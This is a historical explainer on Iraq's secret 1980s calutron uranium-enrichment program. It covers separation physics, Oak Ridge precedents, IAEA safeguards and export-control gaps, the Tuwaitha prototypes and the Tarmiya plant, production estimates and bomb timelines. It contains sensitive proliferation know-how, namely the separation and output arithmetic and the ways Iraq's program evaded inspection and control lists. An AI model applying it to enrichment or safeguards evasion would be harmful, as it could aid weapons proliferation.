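# Iraq's calutron program before 1991 and the procurement signals that were missed

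## What is a calutron, and why had it been given up?

Iraq's calutron program was a secret attempt in the 1980s to produce uranium for nuclear weapons with large electromagnets. The method, electromagnetic separation (EMIS), bends a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. A calutron, or separator, is a machine that does this on a production scale. The United States built more than a thousand calutrons during the Second World War, made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with them, and had shut down nearly all of them by the end of 1946. Iraq revived the method as its main route to a bomb. Between June and September 1991, after the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, found two industrial-scale calutron sites in Iraq. Officials and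 commentators saw the discovery as evidence of a major failure of Western intelligence.

### Why a uranium bomb needs enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. A uranium-235 atom splits readily when it absorbs a neutron, even a slow one, and releases enough neutrons to split several more atoms. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron strikes it, and each split causes, on average, less than one more, so the reaction dies out.

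Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most commercial power reactors use LEU of 2 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU), though weapon designers usually want about 90%. The IAEA's working figure for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. Plutonium, the other bomb material, is made in reactors and needs no enrichment.

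Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods exploit their difference in mass, which for uranium is only about 1.3%. Because the difference is so small, enrichment plants are large and expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, ranked producing nuclear material as the hardest stage in making a weapon and the most visible one short of a test explosion.

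### How a calutron works

A calutron is a very large mass spectrograph, a laboratory instrument that sorts atoms by mass. It separates uranium isotopes in a vacuum tank between the poles of an electromagnet. At one end of the tank, a source turns uranium vapour into ions, atoms that have lost an electron and so carry an electric charge. An electric field pulls the ions out through a slit and accelerates them into a beam, and the magnet bends their paths into circles. The heavier uranium-238 ions have more momentum, so they swing slightly wider than the uranium-235 ions. After half a turn the beam has split in two, and a pocket at the end of each path catches the ions.

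The size of the gap between the two beams follows from a few lines of school physics. The electric field gives every ion the same energy, and at equal energy an ion's momentum grows with the square root of its mass. So does the radius of its circle. A mass difference of 1.26% therefore changes the radius by half as much, 0.63%. After half a turn an ion is a full diameter, or two radii, away from its starting point, which doubles the effect back to 1.26% of the radius. For the simplest design, with a uniform magnetic field and a half-circle path, the formula is:

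d = R × m / M

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two beams at the collector, R is the radius of the beam, m is the difference in mass (3 units) and M is the average mass (238). With a radius of 100 cm, the gap is 100 × 3 / 238, or about 1.3 cm. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008) give the same example in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a collection of papers from a small Geneva research institute. The formula also fits the American wartime machines. Their first-stage beams had a radius of 48 inches (122 cm), which gives a gap of 0.6 inches, the spacing between collector slits recorded in *Electromagnetic Separation (Calutron) and Thermal Diffusion* (2008), a training module of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

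Real beams are blurred because ions leave the source at slightly different angles and some scatter off traces of gas left in the tank. If the blur is wider than the gap, which is a centimetre or so, the pockets catch a mixture. An operator can sharpen the beam by running it weaker, but this collects less uranium, so every calutron has a trade-off between purity and output.

The main difficulty with a calutron is its low output, because it separates uranium ion by ion. The physicists who first separated uranium this way used beams of less than one microampere, a millionth of an ampere. Even at one microampere, a beam of natural uranium delivers only about one microgram of uranium-235 in a 16-hour day, according to *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, a chapter of the Smyth report, the official 1945 American account of the bomb project. Raising the current is difficult because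 ions of the same charge repel one another, which tends to spread a dense beam. Traces of gas in the tank cancel much of this repulsion, but only up to a limit. Erkman and colleagues put the practical maximum for an industrial machine at about 100 milliamperes, a tenth of an ampere, and at that current one pass enriches natural uranium to only 10 or 20%.

To collect 50 kg of uranium-235 in a year, a plant needs a total beam current of more than 100 amperes, which takes at least 1,000 separators running in parallel. It also needs a second stage of about 300 machines, with weaker and sharper beams, to enrich the product above 90%. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that making one bomb a year would take up to several hundred calutrons. Since 50 kg is twice what the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon, the two estimates are closer than they look.

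Calutrons also cannot run continuously. The product collects in pockets inside the vacuum tank, so operators have to switch the machine off, open it, remove the collectors and recover the uranium chemically. Most of the uranium fed in misses the pockets and settles on the walls and fittings, and staff must wash it off and start again. In the second stage this stray material is already enriched and too valuable to lose, which makes the cleaning slower. At the American plant, only 4 or 5% of the uranium-235 fed into the second stage came out as product. The chemical works needed for this recovery is usually among the largest parts of a calutron plant, and labour costs are high.

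Despite these drawbacks, the calutron has one large advantage. All of its parts, including the magnets, vacuum pumps, high-voltage supplies and ion sources, rely on ordinary physics and engineering. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium gas in fast-spinning cylinders, use far less electricity and fit into small buildings, but they are more sophisticated.

### The Oak Ridge plant

Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California in Berkeley developed the calutron. Lawrence was already known for the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles in a magnetic field. On 24 November 1941 the laboratory took its 37-inch cyclotron apart and reused the magnet to separate uranium. The new machine's name is a contraction of "California University cyclotron". Most physicists at the time expected the method to fail, because they thought the ions would repel one another and scatter any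 useful beam. Lawrence guessed that gas in the tank would hold the beam together, and experiments over the following months confirmed this.

By September 1942 the managers of the American bomb project had to decide what to build, with little evidence to go on. Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges both looked workable in theory, but each needed hundreds of stages and neither had yet separated any appreciable amount of uranium-235. The reactor route to plutonium depended on a chain reaction that nobody had yet achieved. The calutron, however, had separated milligrams of uranium-235. According to the Smyth report, the managers reasoned that if one unit could separate 10 milligrams a day, 100 million units could separate a ton a day, and the only questions left were cost and time. The method looked very expensive but "certain and relatively quick". Because each unit was small and independent, engineers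 could improve the design during construction and add capacity by building more units.

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, authorised a full plant on 5 November 1942 and immediately froze the design of the first units. The plant, code-named Y-12, was built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its calutrons stood in closed loops that the staff called racetracks, where magnets alternated with vacuum tanks to save steel and power. The first loops were ovals 122 feet long, 77 feet wide and 15 feet high. Wartime copper was so scarce that Groves borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the government's vaults for the magnet coils.

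The first racetrack failed soon after it started up in November 1943 because dirt had got into the cooling oil, and the second was running poorly by January. By the end of February 1944 the second had produced 200 grams of uranium at 12%, which was far too little and not nearly pure enough. Four tracks were running by April, though they needed constant attention. The finished plant had 864 first-stage calutrons in nine tracks of 96, and 288 second-stage calutrons in eight tracks of 36. A mostly female workforce ran the machines around the clock.

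The first stage raised natural uranium to about 15% uranium-235, and the second took it to weapons grade. Between January and June 1945 the plant produced about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month. That is 72 kg a year from somewhat more than a thousand machines, which agrees reasonably well with the estimate by Erkman and colleagues of 1,300 machines for 50 kg.

However, a thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which drove liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot and a cold surface, supplied the calutrons with feed slightly richer in uranium-235 than natural uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant also contributed some of its early product. Even slight enrichment of the feed helps considerably, because a calutron's output rises in proportion to the share of uranium-235 in its feed. By the NRC's figures, using 3% feed instead of natural uranium would roughly quadruple first-stage production.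 For the same reason, the Office of Technology Assessment warned half a century later that a state with its own enrichment plant could more than double its capacity by feeding it LEU.

### Abandonment, survival and publication

Gaseous diffusion displaced the calutron. Pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules, which travel a little faster, pass through slightly more often. Each stage enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of stages and an enormous amount of electricity. But the gas flows through continuously, and workers don't have to open tanks and scrub the walls as they did with calutrons. The planners had always expected a bulk process, once it worked, to beat one that passes small amounts of material through an analyser. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had still not met its design goals in late 1944, but by the middle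 of 1945 it had, and it made uranium-235 more cheaply than the calutrons. The army began to close the electromagnetic plant soon after the war ended, and the calutrons stopped enriching uranium in 1946, when every section of the diffusion plant was running.

Other countries went through much the same sequence. In 1949 the Soviet diffusion plant could enrich uranium to only 40% uranium-235, so a group under the physicist L. A. Artsimovich ran an experimental calutron around the clock for a month and brought 400 grams of the material to between 92 and 98%. Engineers fixed the diffusion plant's faults at the end of 1950, and the Soviet government decided against a large electromagnetic plant. Britain completed its first large separator early in 1950 but lost interest in high output once its diffusion plant at Capenhurst started up later in the decade. France and China also built calutrons for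 smaller jobs and used diffusion for bulk enrichment. Erkman and colleagues, who collected these histories, found that none of the countries had made the calutron its lasting method of large-scale uranium enrichment.

A few of the Oak Ridge calutrons survived because, unlike a diffusion plant, they could separate the isotopes of almost any element, and research and medicine need small amounts of many isotopes. Two of the nine calutron buildings kept their equipment. One was a pilot plant with four machines, and the other was a production hall with 72 second-stage machines. By November 1945 the pilot plant was separating two isotopes of copper. According to the NRC, Oak Ridge went on to run 30 calutrons for a total of 4 million hours, producing 250 kg of material enriched in 232 isotopes. One of them, thallium-203, was the starting material for a tracer that doctors use to diagnose heart disease.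 The US Department of Energy shut the machines down in 1998, when sales fell. Calutrons were therefore still producing isotopes for civilian use throughout the 1980s, though many people by then regarded them as relics.

Its design was also public. The Smyth report omitted the interesting technical details in 1945 for security reasons, but the American government later released most of them, first in research reports between 1949 and 1952 and then in more specialised reports from late 1955. Inventors patented important components in the same years. The Soviet Union described more than a dozen of its own large separators at a conference in Geneva in 1958.

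Erkman and colleagues give two reasons for this openness. First, there was little to protect, because mass spectrographs, electron microscopes and circular accelerators all rest on the same principles, and any laboratory that worked with particle beams already owned similar magnets, pumps and power supplies. Second, during the "Atoms for Peace" years, when President Eisenhower's government was promoting civilian nuclear energy, officials assumed that no country would ever use calutrons to produce enough material for a weapon. That assumption was based on cost and came easily to governments that had diffusion plants, but it was less convincing for a state that could not buy or build one.

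After the mid-1950s, progress in electromagnetic separation appeared mostly in the open scientific literature. Specialists met at twelve international conferences between 1955 and 1992 and generally published the proceedings in a physics journal. Most of the papers dealt with small research separators. The improvements were modest, factors of two at a time, and Iraq's engineers later drew on them.

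### What safeguards and control lists covered in the 1980s

Inspection was one of two systems meant to keep a state like Iraq from getting a bomb. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In practice, safeguards were a form of bookkeeping. A government declared its nuclear plants and its stocks of uranium and plutonium, each plant recorded what came in and went out, and inspectors compared the records with what they could count, weigh and sample. Seals and cameras covered the time between visits. A shortfall would point to diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use.

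Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, the target was to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year, and for natural uranium it was 10 tons within a year. The full accounting system did not cover uranium ore or the concentrate made from it.

This arrangement relied on what a state declared, but a state could build a separate program, with its own uranium and plants, and declare none of it. The agency knew this but did not look for such programs. According to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, officials believed that a secret program would give off no signs that inspectors could detect with the methods of the time. They also thought that governments would never accept inspectors "roaming around in sovereign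 States" in search of hidden plants, and assumed that national intelligence services would find a secret program and tell the agency, which could then investigate.

The standard safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and it allows special inspections at places the state has not declared. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the agency, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the rules had never confined inspectors to declared material, and that officials had speculated about clandestine plants as early as the 1960s. He conceded that in practice inspectors looked only at declared material in declared places. Before the Gulf War, the agency had never carried out a special inspection at an undeclared site. Some former inspectors even said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had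 declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a later review of the standard agreement, rejects that view as contrary to the agreement's text. A secret calutron plant therefore breached Iraq's obligations, but the accounts at its declared sites would show no gap as long as the plant used no material from them.

Export control was the other system. The NPT forbids its members to sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the material it handles comes under safeguards. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, several industrial countries went further and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to withhold goods directly relevant to making bomb material. The Office of Technology Assessment lists reactors, reprocessing equipment (which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel), gas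 centrifuges and gaseous diffusion systems as examples. These controls made it very hard for a state to buy a complete enrichment plant.

Export controls worked much less well against a state that bought parts. A complete calutron, sold as such, would on its face have fallen under the treaty's clause on specially designed equipment. But high-voltage power supplies, machine tools and welding equipment are dual-use items, meaning they have ordinary industrial uses but can also serve a weapons program, and the suppliers' common list did not cover them until 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment singled out the calutron as easier to obtain than the newer methods had been. Its design was available in libraries, and a factory or physics laboratory might plausibly order most of the hardware.

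## Why did Iraq choose calutrons, and how far did it get?

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who revived the calutron in Iraq, had close to ideal training for building one. He grew up in Baghdad, took a doctorate in high-energy physics at the University of Birmingham in 1965 and worked on the first experiments at NIMROD, a large British proton accelerator. According to a profile in the journal Science, he went home in 1966 to join the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, headed the physics and reactor departments at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and left in 1970 for Imperial College London and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Erkman and colleagues count twelve papers of his on accelerator experiments. They say he was back in Baghdad in 1975, while Times Higher Education's *In the news* gives 1974.

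### The bombing of Osirak

By 1979 Jafar was the commission's vice chairman and dealt with the French over Osirak, a 40-megawatt research reactor that France had sold to Iraq in 1976. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The American analyst Albright, who took part in the later inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Iraqi scientists put the reactor's maximum yield at 2 kg of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli estimates about four times as high. In June 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start up, Israeli aircraft bombed it beyond use. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the ruins in 1982, told the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that connects experts with journalists, that Saddam Hussein personally released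 Jafar from detention in early July, a few weeks after the raid.

Historians and participants disagree about whether the raid caused the weapons program. Jafar told inspectors that the raid was a good catalyst and that Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment program without it. In his memoir, he dated the quest for nuclear weapons from the raid, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, working from new Iraqi sources, also concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

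Erkman and colleagues find Jafar's account of the program as a response to Israel implausible. In 1979, an Iraqi engineer whom Jafar had sent to CERN was already asking about the construction of an unusual large magnet, and they infer that Iraq had done a good deal of theoretical work on calutrons by then. Khidhir Hamza, who led the theoretical group in Iraq's gaseous diffusion program, also told Albright that work on related topics began in the 1970s. Jafar had an obvious interest in presenting the program as he did, so his word alone is weak evidence. But both accounts can be largely true, since Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before the raid and the leadership committed money and people to it afterwards.

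Iraq first tried to buy another reactor but soon found that nobody would sell it one. It then began a secret project to build its own 40-megawatt reactor, which it pursued until the late 1980s, and started work on enrichment in parallel. Jafar gave inspectors a further reason for turning to uranium. Osirak had cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency, he said, whereas spending on enrichment would leave the country with factories and trained people it could use for other things.

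### The reasons for choosing the calutron

In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists finished comparing enrichment methods. They ranked electromagnetic separation highest and gaseous diffusion next, and they thought gas centrifuges too difficult for Iraq at the time. Late that year the government formally decided to produce highly enriched uranium and set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar. The goal was to build production units that would each make 15 kg of 93% enriched uranium a year. Iraq's planners treated 15 kg as the amount needed for a first weapon, well below the IAEA's working figure of 25 kg of uranium-235.

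According to Albright, the scientists saw several advantages in calutrons. The open literature described the method well, and its basic physics was not hard to master. Iraqi workshops could design and make the main equipment for prototypes. The feed was easier to produce and handle than the corrosive uranium hexafluoride that the other two methods need. Each separator worked independently, so a breakdown in one would not stop the rest. Using low-enriched feed could greatly increase output. Export control lists did not cover the main equipment or the software for designing it, which made buying easy.

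Calutrons also suited Jafar's engineers, who were fairly inexperienced in the early 1980s, because a calutron, unlike a centrifuge, has no fast-moving parts. The inspectors Davis and Kay write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that electricity was cheap and plentiful in Iraq, where much of the hydroelectric capacity lay idle. The calutron's high power consumption was therefore a minor drawback there.

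The scientists also knew they faced a long period of research before any significant production, high costs, a large workforce and poor use of the uranium. These disadvantages would have been unattractive to a commercial operator, but a government that wanted a few dozen kilograms of uranium for weapons could accept them.

### The other routes

Gaseous diffusion was the second choice, mainly to supply the calutrons with low-enriched uranium. Iraqi engineers planned several hundred stages that would make 4 to 5 tonnes a year, enriched to 3 to 4%. According to Hamza, the leadership wanted diffusion to make highly enriched uranium directly, but would have settled for low-enriched feed if the calutrons succeeded. The method had a long commercial record, but it needed many components that supplier countries controlled and Iraqi factories could not make. The most difficult was the porous barrier,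 because the countries that can make it keep the process secret. Iraqi scientists tried many kinds of barrier and succeeded only with anodised aluminium, which is usually too fragile for an industrial plant. Iraq cut the work back in 1987 and cancelled it in 1989.

Technical failure was probably the main reason, but Iraqi officials gave Davis and Kay another. They had looked at diffusion again as late as 1987 or 1988 and decided against it, partly because they did not think they could buy the supplies without attracting unwanted attention abroad. They said this after inspectors had exposed the program, so they may have simplified their reasons. Still, it is direct testimony that the risk of discovery influenced the choice of method, and it fits the advantage the scientists had noted in 1981, that calutron equipment was on no control list.

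Iraq returned to centrifuges in August 1987, after a quarrel over the calutrons. The leaders of the diffusion group thought the calutrons were progressing too slowly and would never overcome some of their technical problems. They moved to a site of their own north of Baghdad, under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the arms industry. From 1988 German specialists gave them secret drawings, components and advice, and by the end of 1990 a single test machine was enriching uranium. The group hoped to start a plant of 1,000 centrifuges in 1994, which would produce 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

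At about the same time, Iraq took up chemical enrichment, which uses tiny differences in how the two isotopes behave in solution, as another source of low-enriched feed. An older laser effort achieved little. Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods in all, at a cost that Albright puts above $1 billion. Davis and Kay put the value of the whole weapons program, including equipment and people, at $5 to 10 billion. The calutron remained the main route throughout, and three of the other four methods either stayed in the laboratory or at some point served mainly to support it.

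### Prototypes at Tuwaitha

Jafar's team started work at Tuwaitha in 1982. Their first separator, the R40, had a beam radius of 40 cm and a current of about one milliampere. Davis and Kay put the current from the earliest ion sources at half that. The team first separated uranium with the R40 in January 1986, more than four years after the decision to go ahead.

In 1987 the team switched on four larger machines, three with a beam radius of 100 cm and one with 50 cm. The machines began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988. Each source now delivered 85 to 120 milliamperes at the collector, about the practical limit for an industrial machine. The 100 cm machines were supposed to enrich uranium to 12% but usually reached less than 8%.

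Their reliability was worse. Albright reviewed the monthly progress reports that inspectors seized in Baghdad in September 1991. In November 1990, one of the best months, operators started 26 runs on the three larger machines but collected enriched uranium in only 14. Short circuits in the ion sources ended many of the others. The month's output was 44 grams of uranium enriched to 6.5%. Over the whole of 1990, the three machines made about 360 grams, equivalent to running at the design current 15% of the time.

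By Iraq's account, the Tuwaitha machines made 640 grams of enriched uranium between 1988 and 1990, with an average enrichment of 7.2%. Only 7.3 grams were above 20%, and the best sample, a few hundredths of a gram, was slightly over 40%. All the highly enriched material came from the smallest of the four machines in 1989, when its operators ran it for maximum purity and accepted tiny quantities. Hamza called this a trick to quiet the critics of Jafar's late and expensive program. The records are consistent with his explanation, since the machine produced no more highly enriched uranium after 1989.

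### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

In April 1987, before the prototypes were ready, Iraq signed a contract worth about $110 million with a Yugoslav firm for several dozen factory buildings at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. It set aside another $55 million for the chemical works and the power supply. Davis and Kay later estimated that the finished complex would have cost $2 to 3 billion.

In the same month Jafar gave the Atomic Energy Commission a very gloomy report, which Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes in *Unclear Physics*. Two years earlier the scientists had promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying exactly what it would be. Jafar now told his colleagues that they would miss the deadline. The pilot trials were still not giving reliable results, and the other methods had made little progress because the calutrons had taken most of the resources. One commissioner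 asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, but nobody did. Participants remembered the hours-long discussion as the most stressful meeting of the program.

The Americans had taken the same risk at Oak Ridge, but they had far more engineers and industry, and General Groves knew about the failures as they happened.

Iraq planned to install 90 separators at Tarmiya. Seventy would be R120s, first-stage machines with a beam radius of 120 cm and four ion sources each. The other 20 would be R60s, second-stage machines with a 60 cm radius and two sources each, which would enrich the R120s' product to weapons grade. The main building could hold two rows of 35 R120s. According to a schedule from late 1988 or early 1989, engineers would install the R120s in five batches between November 1989 and February 1993.

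Late in 1987 Iraq decided to build a copy of its Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, some 200 km northwest of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. Iraqi contractors built it alone, using the Tarmiya drawings with small changes, so there were no foreign witnesses. Iraq first planned to equip the two plants at about the same pace. In early 1990 the program's managers decided to complete Tarmiya first, because Ash Sharqat was remote and short of housing, and because they could not train enough people for two sites at once when Tarmiya was already short of trained staff.

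After the war, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Al-Anbari (1991), wrote in *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général* that Ash Sharqat had been only a substitute for Tarmiya, and that Iraq had dropped it as an enrichment site and meant to turn it into a plastic-coating plant. Albright's documents suggest otherwise. They show that the plant was 80 to 90% complete in January 1991 and was to stay on standby until it received its own separators in the mid-1990s.

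### What was new in the Iraqi machines

Iraq's machines differed from the wartime calutrons. Albright avoids the word "calutron" for them because their magnets were more advanced, and the Iraqis called them "Baghdadtrons". According to Erkman and colleagues, the main difference was that the magnetic field varied with distance from the centre in a way that focused the beam in two directions, while a uniform field focuses it in only one. Iraq's engineers seem to have given up part of the resulting gain in purity to fit more beams into each first-stage machine. The field design was not secret. Soviet physicists had used such a field in a separator by 1958, and French specialists had recommended it in print in 1965.

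The other improvement was computers, which Jafar wanted to use to avoid needing a workforce as large as Oak Ridge's. His engineers fitted microprocessor controls and fibre-optic links, and made parts with computer-assisted equipment. In the support building at Tarmiya, inspectors found bar codes on the ion sources and collectors, and a computer system that tracked spare parts, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991). Another machine there checked in three dimensions that the parts of each source and collector were properly aligned. Iraqi factories did much of the heavy work. Two of them, al-Radwan and al-Ameer, spent 70% of their effort on separator parts in the year before the war, and had lathes big enough to finish magnet poles 4.5 metres across.

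Davis and Kay wrote that modern controls and good engineering had shortened the stops between runs and raised the share of time the machines ran to more than 50%. They added that Western experts had underrated the method partly by overlooking such gains. Albright's later reading of the monthly reports undercuts part of this claim. Iraqi engineers used "availability" to mean the share of a run during which a separator was collecting uranium, whether or not it was at full current, and they did not count the time between runs. Inspectors at first took the figure for the share of the year at full output, which made the machines look much better than they were. Iraq did have the improved controls, but it had not reached its goal of 55%.

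### How much Tarmiya could have produced

The design figures give the plant's theoretical output in a few steps. Each uranium ion carries one unit of charge, so a beam of one ampere delivers about 213 grams of uranium a day. Seventy first-stage machines with four sources of 150 milliamperes each make 42 amperes in total, or almost 9 kg of uranium a day. If the machines collect for 55% of the year, about 1,800 kg reaches the pockets. Natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235 by weight, so this holds:

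70 × 4 × 0.15 A × 213 g × 365 × 0.55 × 0.0071 ≈ 12,800 g

That is roughly 13 kg of uranium-235 a year, assuming that every uranium-235 ion lands in the right pocket, the chemists recover all of it, and the second stage wastes nothing. The published estimates start from much the same figures.

| Source | Output per year from natural uranium | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi planning study, September 1987 | 12.7 kg of weapons-grade uranium | All 90 machines |
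| Al-Anbari | 12.2 kg of uranium-235 | First stage only, product at 12% |
| Albright | About 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Design currents, 55% running time, no losses |
| Erkman and colleagues | About 14 kg of uranium-235 | Theoretical maximum at 55% |
| IAEA | 15 kg of highly enriched uranium | 90 machines at 55% |
| Davis and Kay | 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium | Design levels |

Most of the small differences come from rounding and from whether the writer counts uranium-235 or weapons-grade uranium, which is 7% uranium-238. Al-Anbari asked the IAEA to correct its figure of 15 kg to 12.2 kg throughout its report, and he had a fair point about the arithmetic.

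Davis and Kay's range is harder to explain. Albright found that inspectors who expected more than 20 kg assumed that the machines would run nearly all the time. Even that would yield only about 23 kg of uranium-235, or 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. To reach 30 kg, Iraq would also have needed stronger beams or enriched feed, both of which were possible. The chemical works at Tarmiya could have handled more than the declared output, and Iraq planned to make a spare source and collector for each machine, which would have shortened the stops between runs. Jafar told Albright in 1996 that once the machines had met their design goals, he would have tried to raise the currents and improve collection rather than change the running time.

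### The search for low-enriched feed

Enriched feed offered the largest potential gain. Uranium at 2.5% contains three and a half times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so using it would raise output from 13 kg a year to about 45 kg. Iraqi estimates for each plant were between 40 and 50 kg, but the 1987 planning study allowed for only 27 kg. The higher figure depended on bringing the R60s up to 100 milliamperes per source, because the small second stage could not otherwise have kept up.

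According to the same study, Tarmiya would have produced its first 15 kg around January 1993 if fed natural uranium, but by August 1991 if fed from a stock of 1.7 tonnes enriched to 2.5%. The earlier date is close to when Iraq hoped to have a bomb, in the summer of 1991.

The study's figure of 1.7 tonnes is very close to the 1.77 tonnes of Italian uranium, enriched to 2.6%, that Iraq held under IAEA safeguards. The scientist who wrote the study told inspectors that someone had given him the figures and that he did not know about the Italian uranium, but Albright reads the study as a strong hint that Iraq planned to divert it. The stock contained about 46 kg of uranium-235, less than the 75 kg whose loss the IAEA aimed to detect within a year, though inspectors did have a record of the material. Iraq never diverted it.

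Instead, Iraq looked for material that was not under safeguards. In the late 1980s it hoped to obtain low-enriched uranium from Brazil, which then had several nuclear sites that the IAEA did not inspect and had imported uncontrolled enriched uranium from China. Brazil denies supplying any. Inspectors found no evidence to refute this and concluded that the attempt had failed.

That left Iraq to make its own enriched uranium. After diffusion faltered, it turned to chemical enrichment, and by 1990 it hoped to make about 5 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 to 8%. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that they had taken up the chemical process to raise the calutrons' output. The agency judged that Iraq had done only limited, basic laboratory work on solvent extraction, one of the chemical methods. The calutrons at Tarmiya therefore ran on natural uranium to the end.

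### Iraq's calutrons in January 1991

Engineers installed the first eight R120s at Tarmiya between February and September 1990. They were assembling the next 17, none of them complete, when the bombing began in January 1991. The last 45 were only planned. No R60 had run, and the building for the R60s was unfinished. The chemical recovery buildings were also unfinished, so staff sent the collectors back to Tuwaitha to extract the uranium.

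The eight machines ran badly, with poorly made vacuum parts and unreliable ion sources. The designers wanted 150 milliamperes from each source, but through 1990 the sources often failed to pass 100. Davis and Kay describe one separator that was available 15 to 25% of the time, with sources approaching 100 milliamperes. Iraq declared an average availability of 15% for all eight. In the best month, November 1990, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, which Albright calculates as 5% of what eight machines should have made.

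Davis and Kay put the total at about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, and Albright puts it at 685 grams, also at 4%. They agree that almost none of it, if any, was enriched above 10%. Adding the 640 grams from Tuwaitha brings the program's whole output to about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium. This contained only about 70 grams of uranium-235, about 0.3% of the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. The IAEA finally concluded that Iraq had produced no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by any method, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of agency documents by the Federation of American Scientists.

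### How long until a bomb?

Davis and Kay judged that the calutrons put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. Counted from January 1991, that means between mid-1992 and mid-1993. In August 1991, the IAEA's inspectors thought it possible, though far from certain, that Tarmiya would have needed another 18 to 36 months to reach full output. They expected its problems with staff, feed and graphite for the collectors to have caused only temporary delays.

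Albright reached similar dates but treated them as the earliest possible. He took Iraq's installation schedule, added the 6 to 12 months by which it had already slipped, and assumed that every machine would work as designed. Iraq would then have had its first 15 kg in the first half of 1992 with low-enriched feed, or in mid-1993 with natural uranium. To meet the 1992 date, Iraq would have needed either the feed it had failed to buy or the Italian stock. Because the machines did not work as designed, Albright thought the real dates would have been at least a year or two later.

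The production figures support the longer estimate. In November 1990 Tarmiya collected about 6 grams of uranium-235, and the full plant would have had to collect more than a kilogram a month, over 170 times as much. Installing the missing machines would have raised output about ninefold, and making them all work properly would have raised it about another twentyfold. Oak Ridge had recovered from its bad start within months, but after nearly a year at Tarmiya the Iraqis described the first group of separators as a research stage, which they had not planned it to be.

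Braut-Hegghammer's book places the technical trouble in a wider account of how Saddam's state worked. He had weakened formal institutions to keep power in his own hands, which left him no independent way to check what his scientists told him. The agencies in the program blamed one another for delays. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) recounts in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that the scientists eventually blamed an agency under Kamel, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the scientists. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. Hymans (2012) argues more generally in *Botching the Bomb* that weapons projects since the 1970s have slowed down mostly because the states running them manage them badly.

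Braut-Hegghammer still thinks that the program had begun to make some progress after Kamel's reorganisation, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Albright also saw no reason why Tarmiya could not have come close to full operation with enough time and money, because the technology is fairly straightforward. The sceptical histories therefore put an Iraqi bomb perhaps two or three years later, but they do not show that calutrons could not have worked. The centrifuge group, with its German help, might have produced enough enriched uranium for one at about the same time.

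In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to build a bomb within six months. It would use highly enriched fuel from Iraq's research reactors, which was under IAEA safeguards, rather than rely on the calutrons. The program was several months behind when the bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright thought Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991, and that a warhead for a missile would have taken considerably longer.

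## How did Iraq buy the parts without revealing their purpose?

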